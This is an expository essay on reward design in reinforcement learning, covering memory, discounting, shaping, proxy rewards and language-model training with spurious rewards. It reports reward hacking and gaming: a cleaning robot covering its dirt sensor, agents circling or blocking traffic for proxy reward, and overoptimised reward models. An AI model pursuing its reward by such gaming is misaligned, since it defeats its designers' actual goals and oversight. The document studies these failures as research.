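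Memory is less effective when the designer penalises variance, which measures how widely the total reward varies. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Suppose a policy's score is its mean total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1. The agent can follow this better policy only if it remembers the first reward.

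Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to temporal γ-indifference and say that a larger state overcomes it. They are right about the best policy, since the designer can reward a total of exactly 1. But a larger state is not enough to rank every policy, because a variance penalty also violates independence. A certain total of 2 scores 2 and a certain total of 0 scores 0, but an even chance of the two scores 1 − 3 = −2. The designer therefore prefers a certain 2 to a certain 0 but prefers a certain 0 to an even chance of 2 or 0, which independence rules out.

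### People who discount at different rates

A robot that serves two people may need to combine their rewards when one person is more patient than the other. If their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5 and their rewards start with equal weights, the weights after three steps are 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.5³ = 0.125. The patient person's reward then counts almost six times as much as the other's, so no single discount factor describes the combination.

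*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves this more generally. It assumes that each person's preferences and the combined preference satisfy the classical axioms, and that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match the preferences held tomorrow. It also requires the combined preference to rank two options equally whenever everyone is indifferent between them. A theorem by John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant.

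Now compare two futures that follow the same first step. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between them in value for each person, and γ_c the combined discount factor. Consistency over time requires

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ_c (w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

If the second person is indifferent between the futures, then D₂ = 0 and γ_c = γ₁. If the first person is indifferent instead, γ_c = γ₂. Both equations can hold only if the two people have the same discount factor.

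The problem also arises within one person. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, which is worth 3.20 in total. But an agent without memory faces the same choice every day, so it plays forever, which is worth only 1.00. Working from the start would have been worth 3.00.

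Pitis's solution adds one number per objective to the state, which in the example lets the agent remember how far each objective has been discounted. On the first day, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. On the second day, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent starts working and keeps working.

The solution is less attractive when the objectives belong to different people. After 20 steps, the patient person's weight is more than 100,000 times the other's, so the robot almost ignores the impatient person, even though that person may still be there and want things. Pitis also proposes a scheme that gives up some consistency over time to treat successive generations more fairly.

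### Reward machines and temporal logic

Designers can use a reward machine to decide what the state should remember. A reward machine is a small diagram of the stages of a task. Events move the machine from one stage to the next, and each move may carry a reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot on a 12 × 9 grid that must visit a coffee machine and then an office.

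The reward depends on the robot's history as well as its position, because reaching the office gives a reward of 1 only if the robot has already visited the coffee machine. The reward machine starts in the stage "no coffee", moves to "has coffee" when the robot reaches the coffee machine, and gives a reward of 1 when the robot then reaches the office. The reward is Markov on the combination of position and stage, so standard learning algorithms apply. With 108 positions and 2 stages before the task is finished, there are 216 combinations, far fewer than the number of possible histories.

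Someone has to build a reward machine by hand or have the agent learn it from experience. The agent also needs a detector for each event, and most methods for learning reward machines assume that these detectors are always right. If a sensor wrongly reports coffee, the robot may head for the office too early, and a machine learned from such reports may also be wrong. Parac and colleagues' method learns the machine from uncertain reports and keeps a belief about the current stage. In their tests, it did about as well as methods given handmade machines, and better than a neural network that had to learn what to remember. Reward machines also have a fixed, finite number of stages, so they cannot keep an exact running total that may grow without limit.

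Temporal logic lets the designer write the task as a formula instead. The coffee task becomes "eventually reach the coffee machine and, after that, eventually reach the office". Standard algorithms translate such formulas into automata, which resemble reward machines and provide the same kind of memory. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, or larger still. It may also be impossible to tell during a run whether the formula is true, because no finite history proves that the robot will never reach the office. A formula is only true or false of a history, so the designer needs something more to express how much better one success is than another.

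### What the agent is able to do

Some instructions are about what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent can satisfy this instruction without ever going back.

Suppose a delivery robot can save time by dropping down a ledge that it cannot climb. The designer should penalise the drop if the building has no other way up, but the drop is harmless if there is a ramp nearby. If both buildings are modelled with the same states and actions, an ordinary reward function gives the drop the same reward in both. Skalse and Abate represent this rule with a reward that also depends on the transition function, R(s, a, T). They prove that in any one environment some ordinary reward ranks policies in the same way, but that no single ordinary reward does so in every environment,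 unless the dependence on T makes no real difference.

Letting the robot remember its past does not fix this, because two robots with identical histories can stand at the same ledge in different buildings. The designer could add the ramp to the state, but would have to foresee every feature that affects the way back. Linear temporal logic does not help either, because its formulas describe only what happens along one history. Computation tree logic can express many modal instructions because it also describes the alternatives that branch off at each point, but checking the instructions requires knowing the transitions.

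Skalse and Abate argue that listing every state with no way back defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents pursue tasks in unknown environments. The argument is persuasive for a robot sent into unfamiliar buildings, but less so for one in a warehouse with a fixed map. They also explain why a designer might want a modal task. An agent trained in simulation to avoid places from which it could quickly reach danger has a margin of safety if the simulation underestimates the risk.

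### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues answer most of these objections by arguing that a single scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, different trade-offs between present and future, and either risk-seeking or risk-averse preferences. They regard methods designed for multiple objectives or for risk as solutions to special cases, and prefer the more general approach of maximising cumulative reward.

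Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) dispute this preference in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argue that learning with several rewards captures important aspects of intelligence that a scalar reward does not. Skalse and Abate note that this case relies on qualitative arguments and biological evidence, whereas their own results are mathematical and concern only which goals a reward can express.

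The list in *Reward is enough* is defensible if the reward may depend on the past. The paper's definition of reward, a scalar observation that the agent receives, allows this. Weighted combinations need no memory when the objectives share a discount factor. Trade-offs between objectives with different discount factors need the current weights in the state, and risk-averse utilities need the running total. But no scalar reward, even one with memory, can reproduce the full ranking of policies for a designer who limits an expected total or maximises the smaller of two expected returns. The theorems do not establish whether an intelligent agent needs goals of this kind.

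## Reward as a statement of the goal and as a training signal

Even when a Markov reward function can express a goal, it is never the only correct one, because changes such as doubling every reward leave the ranking of policies the same. The true reward, which ranks behaviour as the designer would after full consideration, is therefore at most a class of functions.

How many rewards count as equivalent depends on what the designer wants to preserve. If only the best policy in the present house matters, the reward for cleaning can be −4 instead of −1, since cleaning stays optimal. But if clean floors start to get dirty more often, the two rewards can lead to different policies. With −4, cleaning stops being worthwhile once the chance of a clean floor getting dirty passes about 0.14 per step, compared with 0.89 for −1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward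 Learning* (2022) characterises the changes to a reward that preserve optimal policies. These changes also matter for reward learning, because evidence from people usually leaves their reward ambiguous.

### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a large family of harmless changes in 1999. The designer picks any function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each state, and adds

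F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over n steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions cannot change the state it starts from, so for every policy π

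V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s),

where V′ is the value under the new reward. From any given state, all policies lose the same amount. Their order stays the same, and so does every optimal policy. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, proves the result for optimal policies by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation.

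For the cleaning robot, let Φ(Clean) = 5 and Φ(Dirty) = 0, with γ = 0.9.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the dirty floor | −1 | −1 + 4.5 − 0 = 3.5 |
| Wait on a dirty floor | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Wait, and the floor stays clean | 1 | 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5 |
| Wait, and the floor gets dirty | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |

Waiting on a clean floor now earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.05 on average. If the robot cleans whenever the floor is dirty, the Bellman equations give V′(Clean) = 0.365 / 0.109 ≈ 3.35 and V′(Dirty) = 3.5 + 0.9 × 3.35 ≈ 6.51. The value of Clean has fallen by exactly 5, and the value of Dirty is unchanged. Waiting one step before cleaning a dirty floor is worth 0.9 × 6.51 ≈ 5.86, as before. This is less than 6.51, so cleaning at once is still optimal.

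Adding a constant to every reward in an endless task is a special case of potential-based shaping. With γ = 0.9, setting Φ to −100 in every state adds −90 + 100 = 10 to the reward at each step. In a task that ends after n steps, however, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains. Here it equals −100γⁿ, a penalty that shrinks as the episode gets longer, so the agent gains by delaying the end. This is why a bonus on every step could keep the earlier agent in its maze. The designer can avoid the problem by setting the potential of the final state to zero.

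### Bonuses that change the goal

Other bonuses for progress can reward the wrong behavior. In Klassen's example, a cyclist loses 1 for each move and earns 100 at the goal, without discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so the cyclist gains 1 by going forward and back. Repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal.

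Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. A potential that rises by 3 with each position prevents this, because moving back then subtracts an extra 3 from the reward. Going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

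The faulty bonus rewards progress as an end in itself, although progress is a means of reaching the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a simple example in which conflating means with ends even slightly produces a policy that performs poorly under the true reward.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack this guarantee. Designers who use such bonuses have to check for themselves that the robot still does the intended task.

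### A reward that helps the agent learn

Shaping lets a designer separate the reward that defines the task from the reward that helps the agent learn it. Under the original rewards, value iteration starting from a guess of zero takes three rounds to choose cleaning. Under the shaped rewards, it chooses cleaning in the first round, because cleaning earns 3.5 immediately and waiting earns 0.

Keeping the original rewards and starting from a guess of 5 for Clean and 0 for Dirty has the same effect. Wiewiora proves a similar result for learning agents in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. An agent whose initial Q-values come from the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. A potential therefore works like an initial guess about which states are promising, and experience can correct it.

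The most helpful choice of the potential Φ would be the optimal value V⋆. The robot's best action would then always have a value of 0, and waiting on a dirty floor would immediately give a reward of −0.65, so the robot could choose correctly by considering only the next reward. A designer who knew V⋆ would hardly need the robot to learn, so in practice the potential is an estimate. In one experiment that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid to a goal, and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 roughly estimates the number of steps left, and the potential is the negative of that estimate.

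Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses one reward function to specify the task and another to train the learner. A teacher who already knows the optimal policy designs the training reward, which should preserve the optimal policies, be easy to interpret and speed up learning. In one version, the teacher adapts the training reward to the learner's current policy, so it changes over time even though the task stays the same.

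### The reward design problem

We can now ask which reward is best for training a particular agent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, define a reward design problem by an environment E, a set of candidate reward functions, a learning algorithm A and a fitness function F, which scores the policy that comes out of training. If π_R is the policy that A produces in E from the reward R, the designer wants

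R⋆ = argmax_R F(π_R).

Here F expresses the designer's goal, and R is a tool for achieving it. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg developed this approach in a series of papers beginning in 2009. They argued that the best reward for an agent with limited abilities may differ from the designer's objective.

Suppose F is the expected return under the original rewards, and the robot can plan only two steps ahead. The return it calculates is −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 for cleaning and 0 for waiting, so it never cleans. If the designer changes the reward for cleaning to 0, the calculated return for cleaning rises to 0.9 and the robot cleans. F from a dirty floor then rises from 0 to 6.51. A robot that could plan without limit would gain nothing from the change, since it would already find the best policy for the original rewards.

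The new reward suits only some robots. A robot that plans a single step ahead still has no reason to clean, because cleaning and waiting both earn 0. A reward that makes up for one agent's weakness can also mislead a better agent. If the dog made the floor dirty again at once, a far-sighted robot with the new reward would still clean it, although the original rewards would favour leaving it dirty.

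In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth and colleagues confirmed through computational experiments that a reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works well with one algorithm but not with another. They then observed experts designing rewards by trial and error and found similar overfitting. The experts usually judged how good each state and action was by itself. This led to rewards that specified the wrong task, because the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time. So if a designer keeps a reward because one algorithm learned well from it, the reward is weak evidence of what the designer wants.

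Language models can now do much of this trial and error. In Liu and colleagues' method, a language model writes small reward components, the program combines them in a weighted sum, and agents train on the result. The program keeps components that improve performance and returns to an earlier set if no new version does well enough. On 17 simulated robot tasks, the method beat earlier ones by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation. By Liu and colleagues' definition, π_R depends on the algorithm as well as the reward, although they also write that the choice of reward entirely determines what the agent learns. Someone also has to supply F, and the search cannot detect errors in it.

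### Whether the agent pursues its reward

A correct reward need not produce an agent that wants what the reward measures. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes this argument about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning. REINFORCE, one of the simplest, uses the update

θ ← θ + ηG ∇ log π_θ(a | s).

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, G is the return and η is a small step size. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient, ∇ log π_θ(a | s), makes action a more likely in state s. The return determines only how far the weights move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. The policy does not have to represent or predict the reward.

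Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward to completing its task when it can have only one. He describes a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. The computations guiding the robot at that moment are probably about trash, so the update strengthens them. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but it has no reason to press it unless training has already strengthened a tendency to seek reward.

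Turner answers the objection that training selects agents for high reward by arguing that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot puts trash away in a blue room, training could just as well produce a robot that cares about blue walls. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success, but people do not mainly aim at that.

The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy assume that the agent explores thoroughly, so they do not settle the question either. Turner gives the example of drugs that would be extremely rewarding but are on the other side of the world. Value iteration would propagate their high value back to the agent's current state, and the resulting policy would be to travel to get them. A real agent learns only from what it tries, and trying every action at least once would quickly destroy it.

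He also makes the stronger claim that reward should not be understood as a statement of how good outcomes are, because its function is to reinforce certain computations. This is right about the training update, which works the same way whether or not the reward represents anyone's goal. But it is too strong as a claim about designers, who can use the same reward values to rank policies and to train an agent.

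The argument does not apply to agents that plan to maximise reward. The cleaning robot covered its dirt sensor because it calculated that this would earn more reward. Turner limits his main claim to methods without such planning, although he expects its lessons to hold more widely.

I think the best reply starts from the breadth of training. Training tends to weaken any habit that reduces reward in situations the agent often meets. If the agent is trained to write sonnets, solve mazes and repair code, reward may be the main thing that successful behaviour across these tasks has in common. Turner accepts that broad training could strengthen reward-focused thinking, but says it would also strengthen an interest in the tasks themselves. His argument is weaker for language models, because they are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins and so may already have thoughts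 about reward that it could strengthen. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not analysed this case.

Good performance in training doesn't show which of two motives an agent has if both produce the same behaviour. To distinguish them, researchers have to change the situation so that the motives lead to different actions. Lauro Langosco and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

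This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct. An agent that pursued the coin would have scored just as well in training. The result supports Turner's point that training also selects for whatever accompanies reward. However, it comes from a simple game, and varying the coin's position during training would favour an agent that follows the coin.

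### Models that improve under random rewards

Experiments with language models show that training can also raise a score when the reward contains no information about the task. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check normally gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced this check with several other rewards and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. The table shows how much its accuracy rose on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

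| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

Similar rewards often failed to help models from the Llama3 and OLMo2 families.

The gain from random rewards is the hardest to explain. Suppose a check wrongly rewards incorrect answers with probability ρ⁺ and wrongly rejects correct ones with probability ρ⁻. If the errors are otherwise random, the average reward is

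ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)r,

where r is the correct reward. When both error rates are 0.4, this is 0.4 + 0.2r. The constant is harmless because every response earns exactly one reward, so the noisy reward belongs to the same class as the correct one and merely gives a weaker signal. When both rates are 0.5, r disappears from the formula and nothing is left to learn from.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports results that mostly fit this account. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% under correct rewards. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

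Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. This favours habits the model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code, without running it, in 65% of its answers. Under spurious rewards, the share rose above 90%. If a habit like this tends to lead to correct answers, strengthening it raises the score.

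Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive a bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. Clipping makes the model's output less varied, but they find that this alone does not improve accuracy. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a more accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. They also report gains for QwQ and Llama models, though the Llama gains are hard to reconcile with the failures that other researchers found.

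Another explanation is that the model's training data already contained the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6% of them from the incomplete text. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse.

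In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) identified middle layers of a Qwen model that trigger the retrieval of memorised solutions after training on spurious rewards, and later layers that adapt the model's internal representations to this shortcut. Their evidence supports the contamination account for Qwen but does not show that contamination causes every gain from random rewards.

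Part of the gain may have little to do with learning mathematics, because adapting to a format can look like better reasoning if the starting score is too low. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model did much better without the official chat template, a fixed format for conversations, and that much of the apparent improvement only brought the trained model up to that level. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised accuracy by 19.4 percentage points over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with official or standardised evaluations, and they also question those scores.

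Memorised answers cannot explain all the newer results. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the language model OLMo-2 on synthetic arithmetic problems. One version came from the end of general pre-training, and the other from early in a later stage that used more carefully selected data. Both received the same responses and random rewards, in 16 runs for each source of responses.

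| Source of responses | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

Both versions trained on the same responses, so Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot account for the difference between them. Mao and colleagues conclude that the choice of starting model affects how much random updates can help.

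The prompt also affects the result. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they randomised the whole prompt, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They suggest that the instruction draws out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to strengthen.

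The best runs make random rewards look more effective than they are on average. The best result was 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, and identifying the best run requires knowing the correct answers, which the reward contained no information about. Random rewards may therefore occasionally produce a large gain without being a reliable way to train, which makes the results easier to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' finding than they first appear.

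A rise in accuracy is poor evidence that a model learned from its reward, unless a comparison run with random rewards does not produce a similar rise. A correct reward can also affect models differently. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo that both started at 3.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic. With the same correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other.

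## What happens when the reward is a wrong proxy

An agent can learn quickly from a reward that ranks behaviour wrongly. Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy reward, which the designer uses in training. Let J(π) and J̃(π) be the expected returns of policy π under R and R̃, respectively. The designer wants J to be high, but the training algorithm measures only J̃. Reward hacking means raising J̃ while lowering J.

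### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J(π) < J(π′) and J̃(π) > J̃(π′).

In their example, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because whenever it ranks one set of rooms strictly above another, the owner values that set at least as much. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values twice as much.

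Ignoring differences in value can also be harmless or harmful. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for every room. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, more rooms are always better, and the proxy and true reward form an unhackable pair. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5.

These proxies are no longer safe once the robot can choose at random. For example, one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.4 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy that leaves out the kitchen scores them at 0.5 and 0.4, but the owner values them at 0.5 and 1.4.

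Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. If the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason is that expected return is linear in the policy's discounted visit counts, ρ_π(s, a). A change Δ in these counts changes the two returns by

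Σ Δ(s, a) R(s, a) and Σ Δ(s, a) R̃(s, a).

If the two rewards rank policies differently and neither is constant, some possible change in policy raises one return and lowers the other. In the cleaning example, cleaning 0.1 less of the attic and one more kitchen changes the proxy return by −0.1 and the true return by +0.9. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't prevent this, because that set still allows small changes in every direction.

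When the set of policies is finite, such as the set of all deterministic policies, a proxy can differ from the true reward and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues claimed that such a proxy always exists if at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. With one state and two actions, for example, a policy is the probability of choosing the first action, so two rewards either agree on whether a higher probability is better or disagree completely. The paper also shows that an agent with the correct reward can rank policies in the wrong order if it plans with a wrong transition model. Even the corrected conditions do not guarantee that a safe alternative model exists.

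A reward can be hackable regardless of how much the designer would lose or whether training would find the bad policy. The definition also includes cases in which the proxy merely omits something good. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because the robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but training would be very unlikely to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking, but they still conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized". That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, since a pair of rewards is hackable even if the designer loses almost nothing in the worst reversal.

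### Rewards for driving

Published reward functions give some idea of how large the errors are in practice. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten in detail. They compared the returns of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

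A designer can easily write such a reward by accident. Suppose a car on a 10-kilometre trip earns 1 per kilometre and loses 3 for a crash. Crashing halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2, while staying parked earns 0. Raising the penalty to 50 corrects this ranking, but driving still earns more than staying parked if the car averages slightly more than 50 kilometres between crashes. A designer who wants at least 500,000 kilometres between crashes needs a penalty of 500,000 on this scale.

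Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even crash rate for each of the nine rewards. Even the strictest reward would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, so real road safety is the wrong standard for it.

A designer may choose a small crash penalty because an untrained car crashes often, and with a realistic penalty it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. This keeps the goal separate from the training signal, but none of the eight closely studied papers that clearly used shaping rewards described that separation. All eight research groups that explained their design process had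 adjusted the reward by trial and error.

The review is strong evidence that the written rewards did not match what people want from a car. It is weaker evidence about how the trained cars behaved. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the trained cars, and they suggest that trial and error had probably caught those.

### Better optimisation, worse results

A proxy can work well at first and fail as the agent improves. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) by writing flawed proxies for several simulated tasks. Optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also varied the agent's network size, training length, action precision and observation noise. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. Sometimes the true reward dropped suddenly at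 a certain size, so a designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why a sensible designer would choose such a proxy. In a traffic simulator, the goal is to reduce everyone's commuting time by controlling a few autonomous cars, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But an agent that maximises average speed uses its cars to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so data on normal driving would not have revealed the problem.

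"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. This definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies. It also excludes small drops in true return during training if the agent still does better than the base policy. But the result depends on which base policy is chosen, so an agent that does much worse than it could is not hacking if it does slightly better than a poor base policy.

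Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the decline for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every response would have been expensive, so a large reward model stood in for their judgement and supplied the true score. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used them as proxies. As they optimised a proxy more strongly, the true score rose and then fell. When the language model wrote several responses and the proxy selected the best, the true score approximately followed

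d(α − βd),

where d measures the distance from the original policy and α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to zero when d = 10, even though the proxy score is still rising. The experiment shows how a weaker model's errors accumulate relative to a stronger one, but the stronger model has errors of its own.

### Treating means as ends

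Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show the danger of rewarding means as ends. The common state, the stepping stone and the goal have true rewards of 0, −1 and M, respectively. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the stepping stone with probability ε at each step. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which always leads back to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

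Let ε = 0.01 and M = 100. An agent that keeps moving spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one on the stepping stone and one at the goal. Its average reward is (100 − 1) / 102, or about 0.97. Staying on the stepping stone earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. Suppose the proxy gives the stepping stone +5 because it leads to the goal. Moving then has an average proxy reward of 105 / 102, or about 1.03, while staying earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Any proxy reward above about 0.99 for the stepping stone has the same effect.

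In their theorem, the proxy is a mixture of the true reward and the long-run value of each state:

(1 − β)R + βV⋆.

With the numbers above, a weight β of about 2% is enough to make the agent stay. For any fixed minimum weight, however small, the agent stays if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The theorem covers only this three-state example and assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the proxy. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures when high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can easily remain in an unrewarding state that leads to them.

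Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must climb a ladder to reach a key. In an experiment with a reward function learned from people, the agent stayed on the top rung because the function kept rewarding it for being close to success. Potential-based shaping would avoid this, because staying at the top would earn no bonus.

### How much a safe proxy has to specify

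In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer must supply to make a proxy safe. They consider objectives that judge only outcomes, such as a reward for curing cancer that leaves the method to the agent. An agent that knows nothing about its environment is probably useless but harmless, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over. A highly capable agent with an arbitrary objective could do far more damage. They call a result catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold V†, which lies between the expected true rewards in these two cases.

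Their bound is

I(R; R̃) ≥ (1/p) D(V† ‖ q).

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy carries about the true reward. Here q is roughly the true reward the designer would get from a capable agent with the best objective chosen without any knowledge of the designer's wishes, plus half its standard deviation. D measures how far V† is from q:

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

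The number p is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. A small p makes the designer's job harder, because the agent will be unable to reach most of the outcomes the designer identifies as safe, and the proxy must also cover the alternatives.

If V† = 0.5 and q = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must then contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the true reward. A person's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so obtaining that information requires at least 2.3 million comparisons. If p is one in a billion, it requires at least 2.3 billion.

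The bound assumes that the agent knows its environment and maximises the proxy perfectly, and that the proxy never changes once the agent starts learning. It also assumes that the outcomes an agent can attain are unrelated to what the designer wants, and that the value of each outcome is independent of the values of the others. This last assumption is the hardest to accept, because it implies that someone who learns that a blackout in one town is bad has learned nothing about a blackout in the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that the bound remains large if similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. The groups must still be independent of each other, although people's values usually have more structure than that.

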